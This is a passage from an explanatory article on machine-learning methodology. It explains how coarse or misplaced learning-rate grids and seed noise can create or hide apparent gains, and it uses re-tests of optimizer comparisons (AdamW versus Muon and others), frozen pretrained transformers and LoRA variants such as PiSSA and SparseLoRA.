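4. The false-negative rate is the share of the reference schedules that are missing from the second list.

| Seeds in the second ranking | False-negative rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.17 |

With one seed, 41 of the 100 best schedules would have dropped out. With 100 seeds, 17 would still have dropped out, although both rankings were equally reliable, mostly because many schedules near the cut-off are almost equally good. This 17 is a baseline for how much two good measurements disagree. With ten seeds, 25 would have dropped out, only 8 more than the baseline, and the very best schedules appeared in both lists, so the researchers settled on ten.

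These rates depend on the task and on the number of near-ties around the cut-off, so the exact numbers don't transfer to other studies. They also come from schedules whose base learning rates had already been tuned, so the differences between the leading schedules are small and seed noise determines much of their order. A one-seed search over rough settings would make fewer mistakes, since bad settings are easy to recognise.

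### Small changes in the learning rate

Jordan measured the small effect of slight changes in the learning rate. He trained 40,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of three learning rates, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and averaged the networks' raw outputs at each rate for every test image. The change in the average output from 0.4 to 0.6 was almost exactly twice the change from 0.4 to 0.5, with an R² of 0.9991 (1 would be a perfect fit).

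The learning rate has a smooth, predictable effect on the average network, which supports treating the average loss as a smooth curve near its minimum. But Jordan needed tens of thousands of runs to see this clearly. He notes that with single runs at 0.5 and 0.55, the variation between runs would usually hide the effect of the rate. Networks at 0.4 and 0.6 had nearly the same accuracy, though the rates differ by a factor of 1.5, which is close to the width of the window that Dufour and colleagues found for image generators. The straight-line relationship broke down when the rate changed by much more than half.

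*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) compares two mixtures of maths and code examples for fine-tuning a language model with a billion weights. Each mixture had 25 runs at each of three learning rates, and only the order of the examples differed within each set of 25.

| Learning rate | Mean gap in loss between the mixtures | Standard deviation between seeds | Chance that one pair of runs gives the opposite sign |
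|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | +0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% |

The better mixture changes between the lowest and highest learning rates, but the mean gap at the highest rate has an uncertainty of about 0.0012, so it may well be zero. The increase in noise is much clearer, with the standard deviation nearly quadrupling when the learning rate quadrupled. Someone who tested only at 0.0002, where the noise is largest, could easily find either mixture better with one run of each.

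The seed can also affect which learning rate looks best. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a method that finds a learning rate on a shallower version of a language model and converts it for the full model. On one seed, a sweep of the full model found a rate that did better than the converted one on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. On two other seeds, the sweep's rate did worse than the converted one on both HumanEval+ and the original HumanEval, so its earlier advantage was probably partly luck. The team did not repeat the sweep on the new seeds, so the best rates there are unknown.

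### Why the range of settings decides which source is larger

The worked model can connect these results. Its formula for the standard deviation of the grid error, ch²/27, where c is the curvature, also gives the standard deviation of the loss when learning rates are drawn uniformly on a log scale from a range centred on the optimum. In that case, h is the width of the range in doublings. The same formula applies because the distance from the optimum is uniformly distributed between 0 and h/2 in both cases.

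The next table uses the illustrative values from before, a curvature of 0.02 and a seed standard deviation of 0.005 nats.

| Range of learning rates | Width in doublings | Standard deviation from the learning rate | Multiple of the seed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 10 | 0.074 | 15 |
| Best quarter of that range (5.6-fold) | 2.5 | 0.0046 | 0.9 |
| 1.7-fold | 0.8 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |

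The first two rows resemble the JumpStart result, where the settings caused much more variation than the seeds across the full search but only about as much in the best quarter. The close match is partly luck, since it depends on the values of c and σ. Real loss curves are also not parabolas over a thousandfold range, and JumpStart varied many hyperparameters at once. But whatever the values of c and σ, narrowing the range to a quarter of its width on the log scale cuts the spread caused by the settings by a factor of 16. This is why the same search can show a very large effect of the settings overall and almost none among the good ones.

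The third row applies to the three neighbouring rates in the image-generator sweep and to Jordan's rates of 0.4 and 0.6. In both cases, the learning rate contributes much less than the seed.

An ordinary comparison that uses a coarse grid belongs in the upper part of the table. With a tenfold grid, the chosen rate can be anywhere within half a step of the optimum, so the error is as large as if the rate had been drawn at random from a tenfold range. In the illustrative example, this error is 1.6 times the seed noise, and the two are equal at a grid factor of about 6.

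We can roughly estimate the break-even factor for the image generators. At sizes B and L, the highest rate was 1.7 to 2.2 times the best one, and guided FID at that rate was 7.7–11.5% worse. If the curve is a parabola and seed variation is 2%, the break-even factor is between about 2 and 4. The true factor is probably somewhat higher, because training was close to failing at the highest rate and the loss was rising unusually fast.

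Dufour and colleagues warn that seed noise hides the differences in a study that tries a few learning rates and reports the best for each recipe. This is true when the rates are as closely spaced as theirs. When the rates are a factor of 10 apart, the error from the learning rate is 5% or more by the same estimate, well above the seed noise.

The main source of uncertainty can also differ between the two methods in a comparison. If a team tunes its new method on a fine grid but runs the baseline at a published or default setting, the main uncertainty is seed noise for the new method and how far the setting is from the best one for the baseline.

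## Published gains re-tested with a better learning-rate search

Repeating a comparison with a proper learning-rate search for both methods can show whether a published gain is spurious. The JumpStart team did this for control policies, and tuning moved behaviour cloning up the rankings. Other researchers re-tested a 2021 claim about reusing language models on images and found the opposite. In re-tests of a series of claims about optimizers for language models, most of the gains shrank but did not disappear.

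### Frozen pretrained transformers

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) started with GPT-2, a language model trained on text. GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind most language models. Most of its weights are in attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, and feedforward layers, which process each position separately. The researchers froze those layers and trained the remaining weights, about 0.1% of the total, on seven new tasks, including image recognition and protein classification.

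The frozen model did about as well as transformers trained from scratch. Lu and colleagues inferred that training on text had taught the frozen layers a kind of computation that works on any type of data.

The researchers trained every transformer at a learning rate of 0.001, except on the protein task, where 0.0001 worked better. When they unfroze the attention and feedforward layers and kept the rate at 0.001, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 32.9%, and some runs on other tasks diverged. They acknowledged that reusing the rate was suboptimal. They also found 12-layer transformers hard to train from scratch on small datasets, so their main comparison used smaller models or published results for several baselines. Two of those published baselines had been tuned extensively, unlike the frozen model, so the researchers had some reason to think the comparison disadvantaged their method.

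Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and three seeds. They used validation data to choose the best rate, which the original code did not do. The ListOps task is to compute the result of nested operations on lists of digits, and CIFAR10-LRA presents the CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale, one pixel at a time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for 12-layer models. "Unfrozen" means that training updated all of the pretrained model's weights.

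| Task | Frozen, rate 0.001 | Unfrozen, rate 0.001 | Frozen, tuned | Unfrozen, tuned | From scratch, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.4 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| MNIST | 98.0 | 93.1 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR10-LRA | 38.6 | 21.0 | 54.7 | 67.8 | 62.0 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the frozen model beats the unfrozen models on all four tasks, but this result reverses after tuning. On CIFAR10-LRA, 0.001 was just below the rate at which the unfrozen models collapsed, and Rothermel and colleagues report that any lower rate in their sweep would have reversed the original result. The frozen model did better at 0.001, probably because so few of its weights were being updated. This is an extreme case of two methods differing in their sensitivity to the learning rate.

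The ListOps figures in the re-test reflect fixes to two errors in the original code, which cut long sequences short and dropped the closing brackets, making many of the problems impossible to solve.

A poorly tuned learning rate also seems to explain part of the trouble with deep models. Lu and colleagues settled for a 3-layer transformer as their CIFAR-10 baseline, which reached 70.3% accuracy. With a tuned learning rate, a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch reached 77.8%.

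### What survived the re-test

Pretraining on text did help. Among the frozen models, the pretrained one beat a randomly initialized one on all four tasks, by 10.5 points on CIFAR10-LRA and 0.5 on MNIST. Among the unfrozen models, pretraining added 5.8 points on CIFAR10-LRA and 0.3 on MNIST, and made no clear difference on the other two tasks. It also saved training time. The unfrozen pretrained model matched the frozen model's best CIFAR-10 accuracy in about 43,000 steps, while the frozen model took about 380,000 to reach it.

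The re-test did not cover the protein task, where the frozen model scored 12.7% against 9% for a published baseline, so that gain remains unchecked. Later work on moving pretrained models to new kinds of data has trained the whole model. ORCA, a 2023 method, trains a new input layer and then fine-tunes everything. García-de-Herreros, Gautam and colleagues, in *What explains the success of cross-modal fine-tuning with ORCA?*, found that training the input layer separately did not help at all on two-dimensional tasks, contrary to the ORCA paper.

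### Untuned rates, misplaced grids and coarse grids

A re-test with a wide and fine learning-rate sweep fixes every fault in the original search at once, so it doesn't show which fault produced the false gain. The researchers may have run a method at a single untuned rate, used a misplaced grid, with every rate on one side of the optimum, or used a coarse grid, with rates on both sides of the optimum but far apart. In the worked model, only a coarse grid's error is limited, so a coarse grid can explain small false gains but not very large ones.

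The frozen-transformer result came from an untuned learning rate. A coarse sweep of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 would have reversed it on CIFAR10-LRA. A finer sweep of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 would probably have confirmed the wrong conclusion, because the unfrozen models collapsed just above 0.001. The only warning would have been that the unfrozen models did best at the lowest rate tried.

### Claims about optimizers for language models

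AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Papers that propose a replacement commonly claim a speedup of 1.4 to 2 times. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested ten alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

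They trained the models on one to eight times the standard amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per weight. To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's final loss against the amount of text and read off how much text AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. If AdamW needs 1.3 times as much, the speedup is 1.3.

The alternatives fall into two broad families. Scalar-based optimizers, such as Lion and MARS, adjust the step of each weight individually, as AdamW does. Matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix and multiply its gradient by other matrices. Muon reshapes each update to be about equally strong in every direction.

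The search had three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and amount of text, the team searched one hyperparameter at a time while holding the others fixed. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing improved. For AdamW they searched eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale, and searched only those for six more combinations. The learning rate was on this list for every optimizer. For Muon and Kron, another matrix-based method, it was the only one.
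3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to set the hyperparameters for the largest model. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size on the standard amount of text. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

In one published example, doubling the warmup length and halving the batch size lowered AdamW's loss by 0.035 with the learning rate unchanged. Many differences between optimizers are no larger than this, so a learning-rate sweep alone can leave a baseline well short of its best. The search itself changes one setting at a time, so it can stop at a combination that would improve only if several settings changed at once.

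### How weak baselines inflated the speedups

Many earlier comparisons ran AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, in which the learning rate peaks at 0.0006. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to 2 times faster at training a model with about 100 million weights. That speedup is as large as the ones several papers claimed for their new optimizers.

Wen and colleagues' sweeps for a 130-million-parameter model show how a poorly chosen learning rate can produce a false gain. AdamW's loss was 3.550 at a learning rate of 0.004, 3.529 at 0.008 and 3.538 at 0.016, and training failed at 0.032. Doubling the amount of text lowered the loss by 0.120, so a baseline's loss would have to be that much too high to give a competitor a false twofold speedup. Extending a parabola through the three measured losses suggests that this would take a learning rate five to seven times too low. The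 GPT-3 rate is 13 times lower than 0.008, although the two recipes also differ in other ways.

The team traced several of the larger claims to their AdamW baselines:

| Optimizer | Earlier claim | AdamW's learning rate in the earlier comparison | Speedup over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 2 | Similar to Sophia's | Scalar-based methods averaged under 1.2 |
| Sophia | 2 | Below 0.0006 | Not significant below 0.5 billion weights |
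| Muon (Kimi team's study) | 2 | 0.0008 to 0.0009 | About 1.3 for small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
| SOAP | 1.4 | Tuned separately | 1.2 to 1.3 at 300 and 520 million |

SOAP's inventors had tuned their baseline independently, and their claim came closest to the re-tested value.

Sophia differs from the other cases because its inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate. However, their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made high rates unstable, so the best rate was much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. A sweep can include the best rate for one codebase but miss the best rate for the task in general, and readers could not detect this from the results table.

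Wen and colleagues also criticized comparisons made before training ended. The loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate decays, so the optimizer with the lower loss partway through training may end with the higher loss. The Kimi team had compared Muon with AdamW on one type of model before the rate had fully decayed, which may have favoured Muon.

### The gains that remained

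In the experiments on models of up to 520 million weights, every matrix-based optimizer beat the tuned AdamW, except SOAP at one setting, where the run failed. The best speedup was a factor of 1.4, at 130 million weights. The next table gives Muon's lead over AdamW in final loss, calculated from the published results.

| Weights | Standard amount of text | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
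| 130 million | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

A coarse grid can't explain the leads in the first three rows. The learning rates were a factor of 2 apart, and AdamW's losses at 130 million weights give a curvature of 0.030. If the curve is symmetric, the grid error is at most about 0.004, while the smallest lead in those rows is 0.011.

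We can also imitate a coarser search by deleting grid points, as Attia and Koren did. If AdamW's grid at 130 million had contained only 0.004 and 0.016, its best loss would have been 3.538, and Muon's lead would have grown from 0.065 to 0.074. With only 0.008 and 0.032, the lead would not have changed. A fourfold grid could have exaggerated the gain a little, but Muon would still have won.

The evidence at 1.2 billion weights is much weaker. Muon's lead with the most text is 0.004, which is about the size of the largest grid error and not far above the seed standard deviation of 0.0027 that the OpenEuroLLM team measured on a small model. Muon led at all four amounts of text, but the four results are not independent, because AdamW used a learning rate of 0.002 every time. If that rate was slightly wrong, Muon's lead would be inflated in every comparison.

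The AdamW baseline's learning rate may have been too high, because the 1.2-billion sweep lists only 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, and the lowest did best. Doubling the rate from 0.002 to 0.004 raised the loss by 0.011, equivalent to a slowdown of roughly 10%. A baseline that is off by one grid step can therefore create a false 1.1× speedup, the same as the reported gain. The check on the fitted formula can't settle this, because it compared the prediction with the best rate in the same sweep.

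Three optimizers (Muon, SOAP and NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW) had speedups of about 1.1 at this size. On ten downstream benchmarks, the models trained on the most text averaged 67.15% with AdamW, 66.98% with Muon and 66.70% with NAdamW, so the lower loss did not improve these scores.

Wen and colleagues fitted scaling formulas to the losses and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with the standard amount of text. The predicted gap is about 0.002, which is smaller than the typical errors of the fits (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon), so either optimizer could have a small lead.

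### How fine the grid must be

Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, come closest to measuring the effect of a coarse grid separately from the other faults. They trained a language model with 162 million weights and tuned four hyperparameters for each optimizer to a local optimum. Neighbouring learning rates differed by a factor of only 1.33.

They then worked out how finely one must search each hyperparameter to distinguish losses of a given size:

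| Difference in loss to detect | Learning-rate factor | Weight-decay factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 1.78 | 3.15 |
| 0.02 | 1.78 | 3.15 or more |

The gap between Adam and Muon was the size shown in the last row. The gap between two versions of SOAP, which differ in how often they update their matrices, was the size shown in the middle row. A grid that is fine enough to compare Muon with Adam may therefore be too coarse to compare two matrix-based optimizers.

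If a learning rate one such step from the optimum raises the loss by the stated difference, the table implies a curvature c between about 0.03 and 0.06. We can use these values in the worked model to check whether Muon's lead of 0.018 would hold on other grids. With a twofold grid, the largest grid error is below 0.008, so Muon always wins. With a tenfold grid, Adam would beat Muon between 16% and 29% of the time, even without seed noise. This assumes that the positions of the two optima relative to the grid are independent and that the loss curves are symmetric.

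The final results include an unusual error bar that measures uncertainty from the grid. It is the difference in loss within the smallest step of the hyperparameter search.

| Optimizer | Final loss | Grid margin | Steps needed, relative to Adam | Time for the same number of steps, relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.982 | 0.008 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.964 | 0.005 | 0.80–0.83 | 1.07 |
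| AdaMuon | 2.950 | 0.003 | 0.74–0.77 | 1.07 |
| SOAP, matrices updated every 100 steps | 2.946 | 0.003 | 0.71–0.74 | 1.2 |
| SOAP, matrices updated every 10 steps | 2.939 | 0.003 | 0.66–0.68 | 3.1 |

Muon clearly beats Adam, but the gap between them is only two to four times the margins, smaller than the order of magnitude Frans and colleagues describe for gaps between optimizers. Muon also stayed ahead when both optimizers ran at twice their best learning rates.

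Every run used the same seed, initial weights and data order. This makes the comparison more controlled but does not remove seed noise, because a different seed could favour a different optimizer. The 0.007 gap between the two versions of SOAP could partly be luck. The three-seed experiment in *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* gives some evidence that the larger gaps are not just luck, because NorMuon, which is closely related to AdaMuon, beat AdamW on every seed.

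The last column matters to anyone paying for the training. SOAP with frequent updates needed a third fewer steps than Adam, but each step took about three times as long, so it would take roughly twice as long to reach the same loss. Muon and AdaMuon kept most of their advantage. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, Ranganath (2026) points out that an optimizer can need less training text than others but more time or memory, and that gains may shrink with fairer tuning or larger models.

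### A benchmark with a different winner

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. They tuned each optimizer on runs with close to the standard amount of training text, then reused the settings for shorter and longer runs because a full search at every length would have taken too much compute.

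At 720 million weights, the best optimizers were MARS and AdEMAMix, which extends AdamW by also averaging gradients over a much longer period. Both are scalar-based. But in the re-test by Wen and colleagues, Muon beat MARS at all 12 combinations of model size and training text, with models of up to 520 million weights.

When Semenov and colleagues reused settings from shorter training runs, the ranking of optimizers depended partly on which optimizer's settings transferred well. After they retuned the optimizers for the 124-million-parameter model at eight times the original length, the matrix-based SOAP and D-Muon (Muon with weight decay applied to all its weights) narrowed the gap to AdEMAMix. AdamW also did better with one of its momentum settings changed from the value most recipes use.

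Wen and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. First, Semenov and colleagues ran their most thorough tuning with small batches, which produce noisier gradients and favour methods such as MARS that average the noise away. Second, at 720 million weights they used larger batches, but with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 that were carried over from smaller models and not tuned for every optimizer. At 520 million weights, Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best.

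If those higher rates also suit the 720-million-parameter models, the benchmark's grid is misplaced for some optimizers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two groups used different data, batch sizes and sequence lengths, all of which can change the best rate, and neither group ran the other's set-up.

The two benchmarks agree that some optimizers beat a tuned AdamW by a modest margin. In the benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, SOAP and D-Muon were also among the leaders in longer runs with 124 million weights and the larger batches. Distributed Shampoo, which is matrix-based like SOAP and D-Muon, ranked first among the tuned entries in the AlgoPerf competition. The order among the new optimizers is far less settled. At the standard amount of text, Muon did best in one study, SOAP in another and neither in the third. Small tuning errors could produce such changes. In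 the experiments by Wen and colleagues at 520 million weights and eight times the standard text, SOAP reached a loss of 2.899 and MARS 2.906. Doubling SOAP's learning rate raised its loss to 2.906, the same as MARS's.

### Extending the grid when the best rate is at its edge

In *AdamW or Muon?*, Lingle compared the two optimizers on a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on about 26 billion tokens. He tried five learning rates for each, from about 0.0001 to 0.002, spaced by a factor of 2. If the best rate for either optimizer was at an end of the grid, he extended that optimizer's grid until the loss stopped falling.

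Bengio and Google advise extending the grid in this way. The extension matters at this model size because the best AdamW rate that Wen and colleagues found was 0.002, the top of Lingle's initial grid. Without an extension rule, a sweep like his could have missed a better rate just above it. However, the rule doesn't make the grid finer, and it covers only the learning rate. Lingle fixed the weight decay and momentum, and used a batch size that had been tuned for AdamW.

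The lowest losses were 2.516 for AdamW and 2.514 for Muon. The 0.002 difference, which Lingle calls nontrivial, is too small to support a conclusion. With the illustrative curvature of 0.02, a twofold learning-rate grid can produce an error of up to 0.0025. Two single runs with a seed standard deviation of 0.0027 also typically differ by more than 0.002.

Wen and colleagues found a lead of 0.019 for Muon, nearly ten times Lingle's, with almost the same model size and amount of text. They had tuned more of Muon's settings, including a separate learning rate for the layers that Muon leaves to AdamW. They also used different text and a different batch size, so the two experiments don't show how much of the larger lead comes from the extra tuning.

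## What published papers search, and what their own tables show

Repeating a comparison with a better search, as Wen and colleagues did for optimizers, takes a lot of compute. But we can partly judge a published gain from the paper alone by checking which learning rates the researchers tried. If the paper reports the score at every rate, we can also leave out some rates and see whether a smaller search would have picked a different winner.

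### What 64 papers on LoRA tuned

LoRA adapts a pretrained language model by freezing its weights and training two thin matrices per layer, whose product the network adds to the layer's frozen weight matrix. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants, many with large reported gains. PiSSA, for example, changes only the starting values of the thin matrices and reports a gain of about 10% on GSM8K.

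*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviews how methods were tuned in 64 papers on LoRA variants, 54 from major conferences and journals and ten preprints. Of these, 46 report results at a fixed learning rate and 18 (28%) report tuning it. Only one covers the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Many of the papers with some tuning give only the final best score, so readers can't tell whether the search included each method's best setting.

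A fixed learning rate doesn't prove that a gain is false, because the rate may happen to suit plain LoRA better.

### Nine variants against plain LoRA

Lee, Ko and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants, using models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, so neighbouring rates differed by a factor of 1.78, and averaged the main results over three runs.

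With tuned learning rates, the methods differed little. On maths problems with the smallest model, the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 percentage points apart. In four other combinations of model and task, where the team compared plain LoRA with four of the variants, the gap between best and worst ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points.

The best learning rates differed much more. On the smallest model, PiSSA's was about 10 times lower than plain LoRA's, and those of two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, were about 18 times lower. The team traced this to the curvature of the loss at the start of training, which was about 10 times higher for PiSSA and up to 100 times higher for the other two. Higher curvature lowers the largest learning rate that works, as in the earlier parabola example.

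The next table shows part of the sweep for a model with 1 billion weights, trained on maths problems with a batch size of 64. Scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 0.000063 | 13.23 | 18.11 | +4.88 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.00036 | 19.73 | 20.59 | +0.86 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
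| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |

A paper that ran both methods only at a learning rate of 0.000063 would have reported a gain of almost 5 points for PiSSA, and one that used only 0.0011 would have reported a loss of more than 4 points. With each method at its best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points, which could easily be luck because the standard error of the difference is about 0.6.

At a fixed learning rate, changing the batch size can also reverse a comparison, because larger batches need higher rates. At 0.0002, plain LoRA was ahead by 0.9 points with a batch size of 16, but PiSSA was ahead by 3.1 points with 64 and 3.7 with 128. Tuning the batch size does not replace tuning the learning rate. At 0.00002, PiSSA reached at most 16.1% across the three batch sizes, but with a tuned rate it reached about 20.6% at all three.

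### Tenfold sweeps from the same data

The full sweep has 12 learning rates, from 0.000011 to 0.0063. Taking every fourth rate gives four possible three-point sweeps, one for each starting point, all with a grid factor of 10. Attia and Koren used the same method on CIFAR-10.

| Rates tried | Plain LoRA's best | PiSSA's best | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000011, 0.00011, 0.0011 | 19.83 | 19.52 | −0.31 |
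| 0.00002, 0.0002, 0.002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.000036, 0.00036, 0.0036 | 19.73 | 20.59 | +0.86 |
| 0.000063, 0.00063, 0.0063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |

Each method wins two of the four sweeps. The second sweep is the most misleading. Nearly all of PiSSA's 3.14-point lead there comes from the grid, because both methods do best at the middle rate, 0.0002, which is PiSSA's best rate in the full sweep but only about a third of plain LoRA's best rate. The problem is hard to notice because neither method does best at the edge of the grid, and the lead's standard error is only about 0.5. More seeds would make the lead look even more secure.

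PiSSA and plain LoRA also split the wins two and two at batch sizes of 16 and 128. Across all 12 sweeps, the results range from a 3.1-point lead for PiSSA to a 1.7-point lead for plain LoRA.

### How far the LoRA result goes

The evidence is strong against gains of 5 or 10 points on these tasks, but weaker against gains of a point or two. With the 1-billion-weight model, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind plain LoRA at ranks of 32 or less, but 0.22 points ahead at rank 128 and 0.33 points ahead at rank 256. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, was about 1 point ahead at rank 8. Some of these differences may be real, but they are not much larger than the variation between runs.

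The team used a fixed learning-rate schedule, warmup and choice of layers to adapt, and a variant might benefit from tuning them. They also acknowledge that the inventors of LoRA-One, which they didn't test, reported a gain of about 2% after a thorough learning-rate sweep. Some variants have other aims, such as making the model forget less of what it learned in pretraining, which an accuracy comparison doesn't measure.

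Two other studies that Lee, Ko and colleagues cite reached similar conclusions. One found that plain LoRA with a tuned learning rate matched or beat most variants, and the other found that the choice of batch size could explain the reported advantages of PiSSA and the variant MiLoRA.

### Six learning rates for SparseLoRA

The PiSSA table compares two methods with very different best learning rates. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2025) make a closer comparison in *SparseLoRA*. Their method skips the parts of the frozen model that matter least for the current input. They claim that it matches the accuracy of plain LoRA and speeds up training by up to 1.6 times.

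In their main experiments on Math10K, a collection of arithmetic problems, they used a learning rate of 0.0003 for both methods. To check that this choice had not biased the comparison, they also tried six rates on a model with 8 billion weights:

| Label | Learning rate | Plain LoRA (%) | SparseLoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00003 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| B | 0.00005 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| C | 0.000095 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
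| D | 0.0003 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E | 0.0005 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| F | 0.00095 | 78.1 | 77.3 |

With all six rates, plain LoRA wins by 0.2 points, 80.2 to 80.0. Suppose that the researchers had been able to afford only three. There are 20 ways to choose three rates from six, and we can work out the best-of-grid result for each:

| SparseLoRA's best minus plain LoRA's best | Sets of three rates |
|---|---|
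| +0.7 | ABF |
| +0.2 | ABC, ACF, BCF |
| 0 | ABD, ACD, ADF, BCD, BDF, CDF |
| −0.2 | ADE, BDE, CDE, DEF |
| −0.4 | ACE, BCE, CEF |
| −0.6 | ABE, AEF, BEF |

SparseLoRA wins 4 times, ties 6 times and loses 10 times. Plain LoRA wins whenever the set includes E, its best learning rate. The methods tie if the set includes D but not E, and SparseLoRA wins if it includes neither. The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, which is larger than the 0.2-point lead in the full sweep.

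Most of these sets are not grids that a researcher would choose. ABF, for example, has a large gap where both methods do best. Only four of the sets are close to evenly spaced on a log scale. In ACD and CDF, neighboring rates differ by a factor of about 3.2, and the methods tie. In ABC and DEF, the factor is a little under 2, and SparseLoRA wins by 0.2 points in ABC and plain LoRA by the same margin in DEF. A careful researcher would have extended three of these grids, because both methods do best at the highest rate in ABC and ACD, and SparseLoRA does best at the lowest rate in DEF. In CDF, neither method does best at the highest or lowest rate, but the grid does not show plain LoRA's small lead.

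Seed noise affects all 20 differences. Khaki and colleagues say they generally run each experiment five times, drop the best and worst runs, and average the other three. It is unclear whether they did this for the sweep, and its scores have no error bars. At a rate of 0.0003, plain LoRA scored 81.0 and SparseLoRA 81.1 in the main comparison, each about one point higher than in the sweep. Both scores rose together, so the cause was probably a change in the set-up rather than the seed, but the shift is larger than any difference in the table.

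On the paper's other swept dataset, a test of commonsense reasoning, the researchers tried learning rates A to D. Both methods did best at C, where plain LoRA scored 87.7 and SparseLoRA 87.4. Leaving out any one rate either keeps LoRA 0.3 points ahead or produces a tie. The result is more stable here because both methods have the same best rate, so their grid errors largely cancel.

The main experiments used a learning rate of 0.0003, where the two methods tie in both sweeps, so they did not show plain LoRA's small lead. But 0.2 or 0.3 points is a modest loss for the faster training, and the paper's main claim still holds in its own sweeps.

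### What a search can detect

Three papers from autumn 2026 describe their searches in enough detail to judge which differences they could detect. The next table applies the formula for the largest grid error, ch²/8, to three grid factors. Its two columns use a curvature c of 0.02, the illustrative value, and 0.14, the steepest estimate in the hypersphere study. A gap larger than the error listed can't come from the grid alone if the best rates are inside the grid and the loss curves are symmetric.

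| Grid factor | Largest grid error, c = 0.02 (nats) | Largest grid error, c = 0.14 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| √2 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |
| 2.99 | 0.006 | 0.044 |

*LayerRoPE* scales the signals passing between a language model's layers according to their depth. The researchers searched grids of learning rates spaced by a factor of 2, extending each grid until the best rate was no longer at its end. They then trained every method at its chosen rate with three seeds, at 58 million and 134 million parameters. LayerRoPE beat Pre-Norm, the standard design, by 0.043 and 0.085 nats, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.016 and 0.014.

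Both leads are larger than any grid error in the table for grids spaced by a factor of 2. But Pre-Norm's best rate at the smaller size, 0.016, was also the highest at which it trained stably. Its loss curve is therefore very lopsided, and the upper limit on its grid error is four times as high, between 0.01 and 0.07 nats for these curvatures. The lead of 0.043 is probably real, but it is less certain than the variation between seeds alone suggests.

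The evidence is weaker at 1.3 billion parameters, where each method had one run at a learning rate extrapolated from the smaller models, 0.002 for Pre-Norm and 0.032 for LayerRoPE. In a separate sweep at that size, with shorter training and a much shorter warmup, the best rates were 0.0005 and 0.001, respectively. Because the recipes differ, the sweep doesn't prove the extrapolated rates wrong, but nobody tested whether nearby rates would have done better. LayerRoPE also had the lower loss in the separate sweep, by 0.143 nats, so it probably does improve on Pre-Norm at this size. But the claim that it matches Pre-Norm's loss with 3.4 times less compute depends on the extrapolated rates.

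At 6.7 billion parameters, every method used an untuned learning rate of 0.0005. One baseline, Post-Norm, ended with a loss of 7.17, while the others ended between 2.4 and 2.6. Post-Norm's best rate at 554 million parameters was one-eighth of that, so we can't tell from this run how it would perform with tuning.

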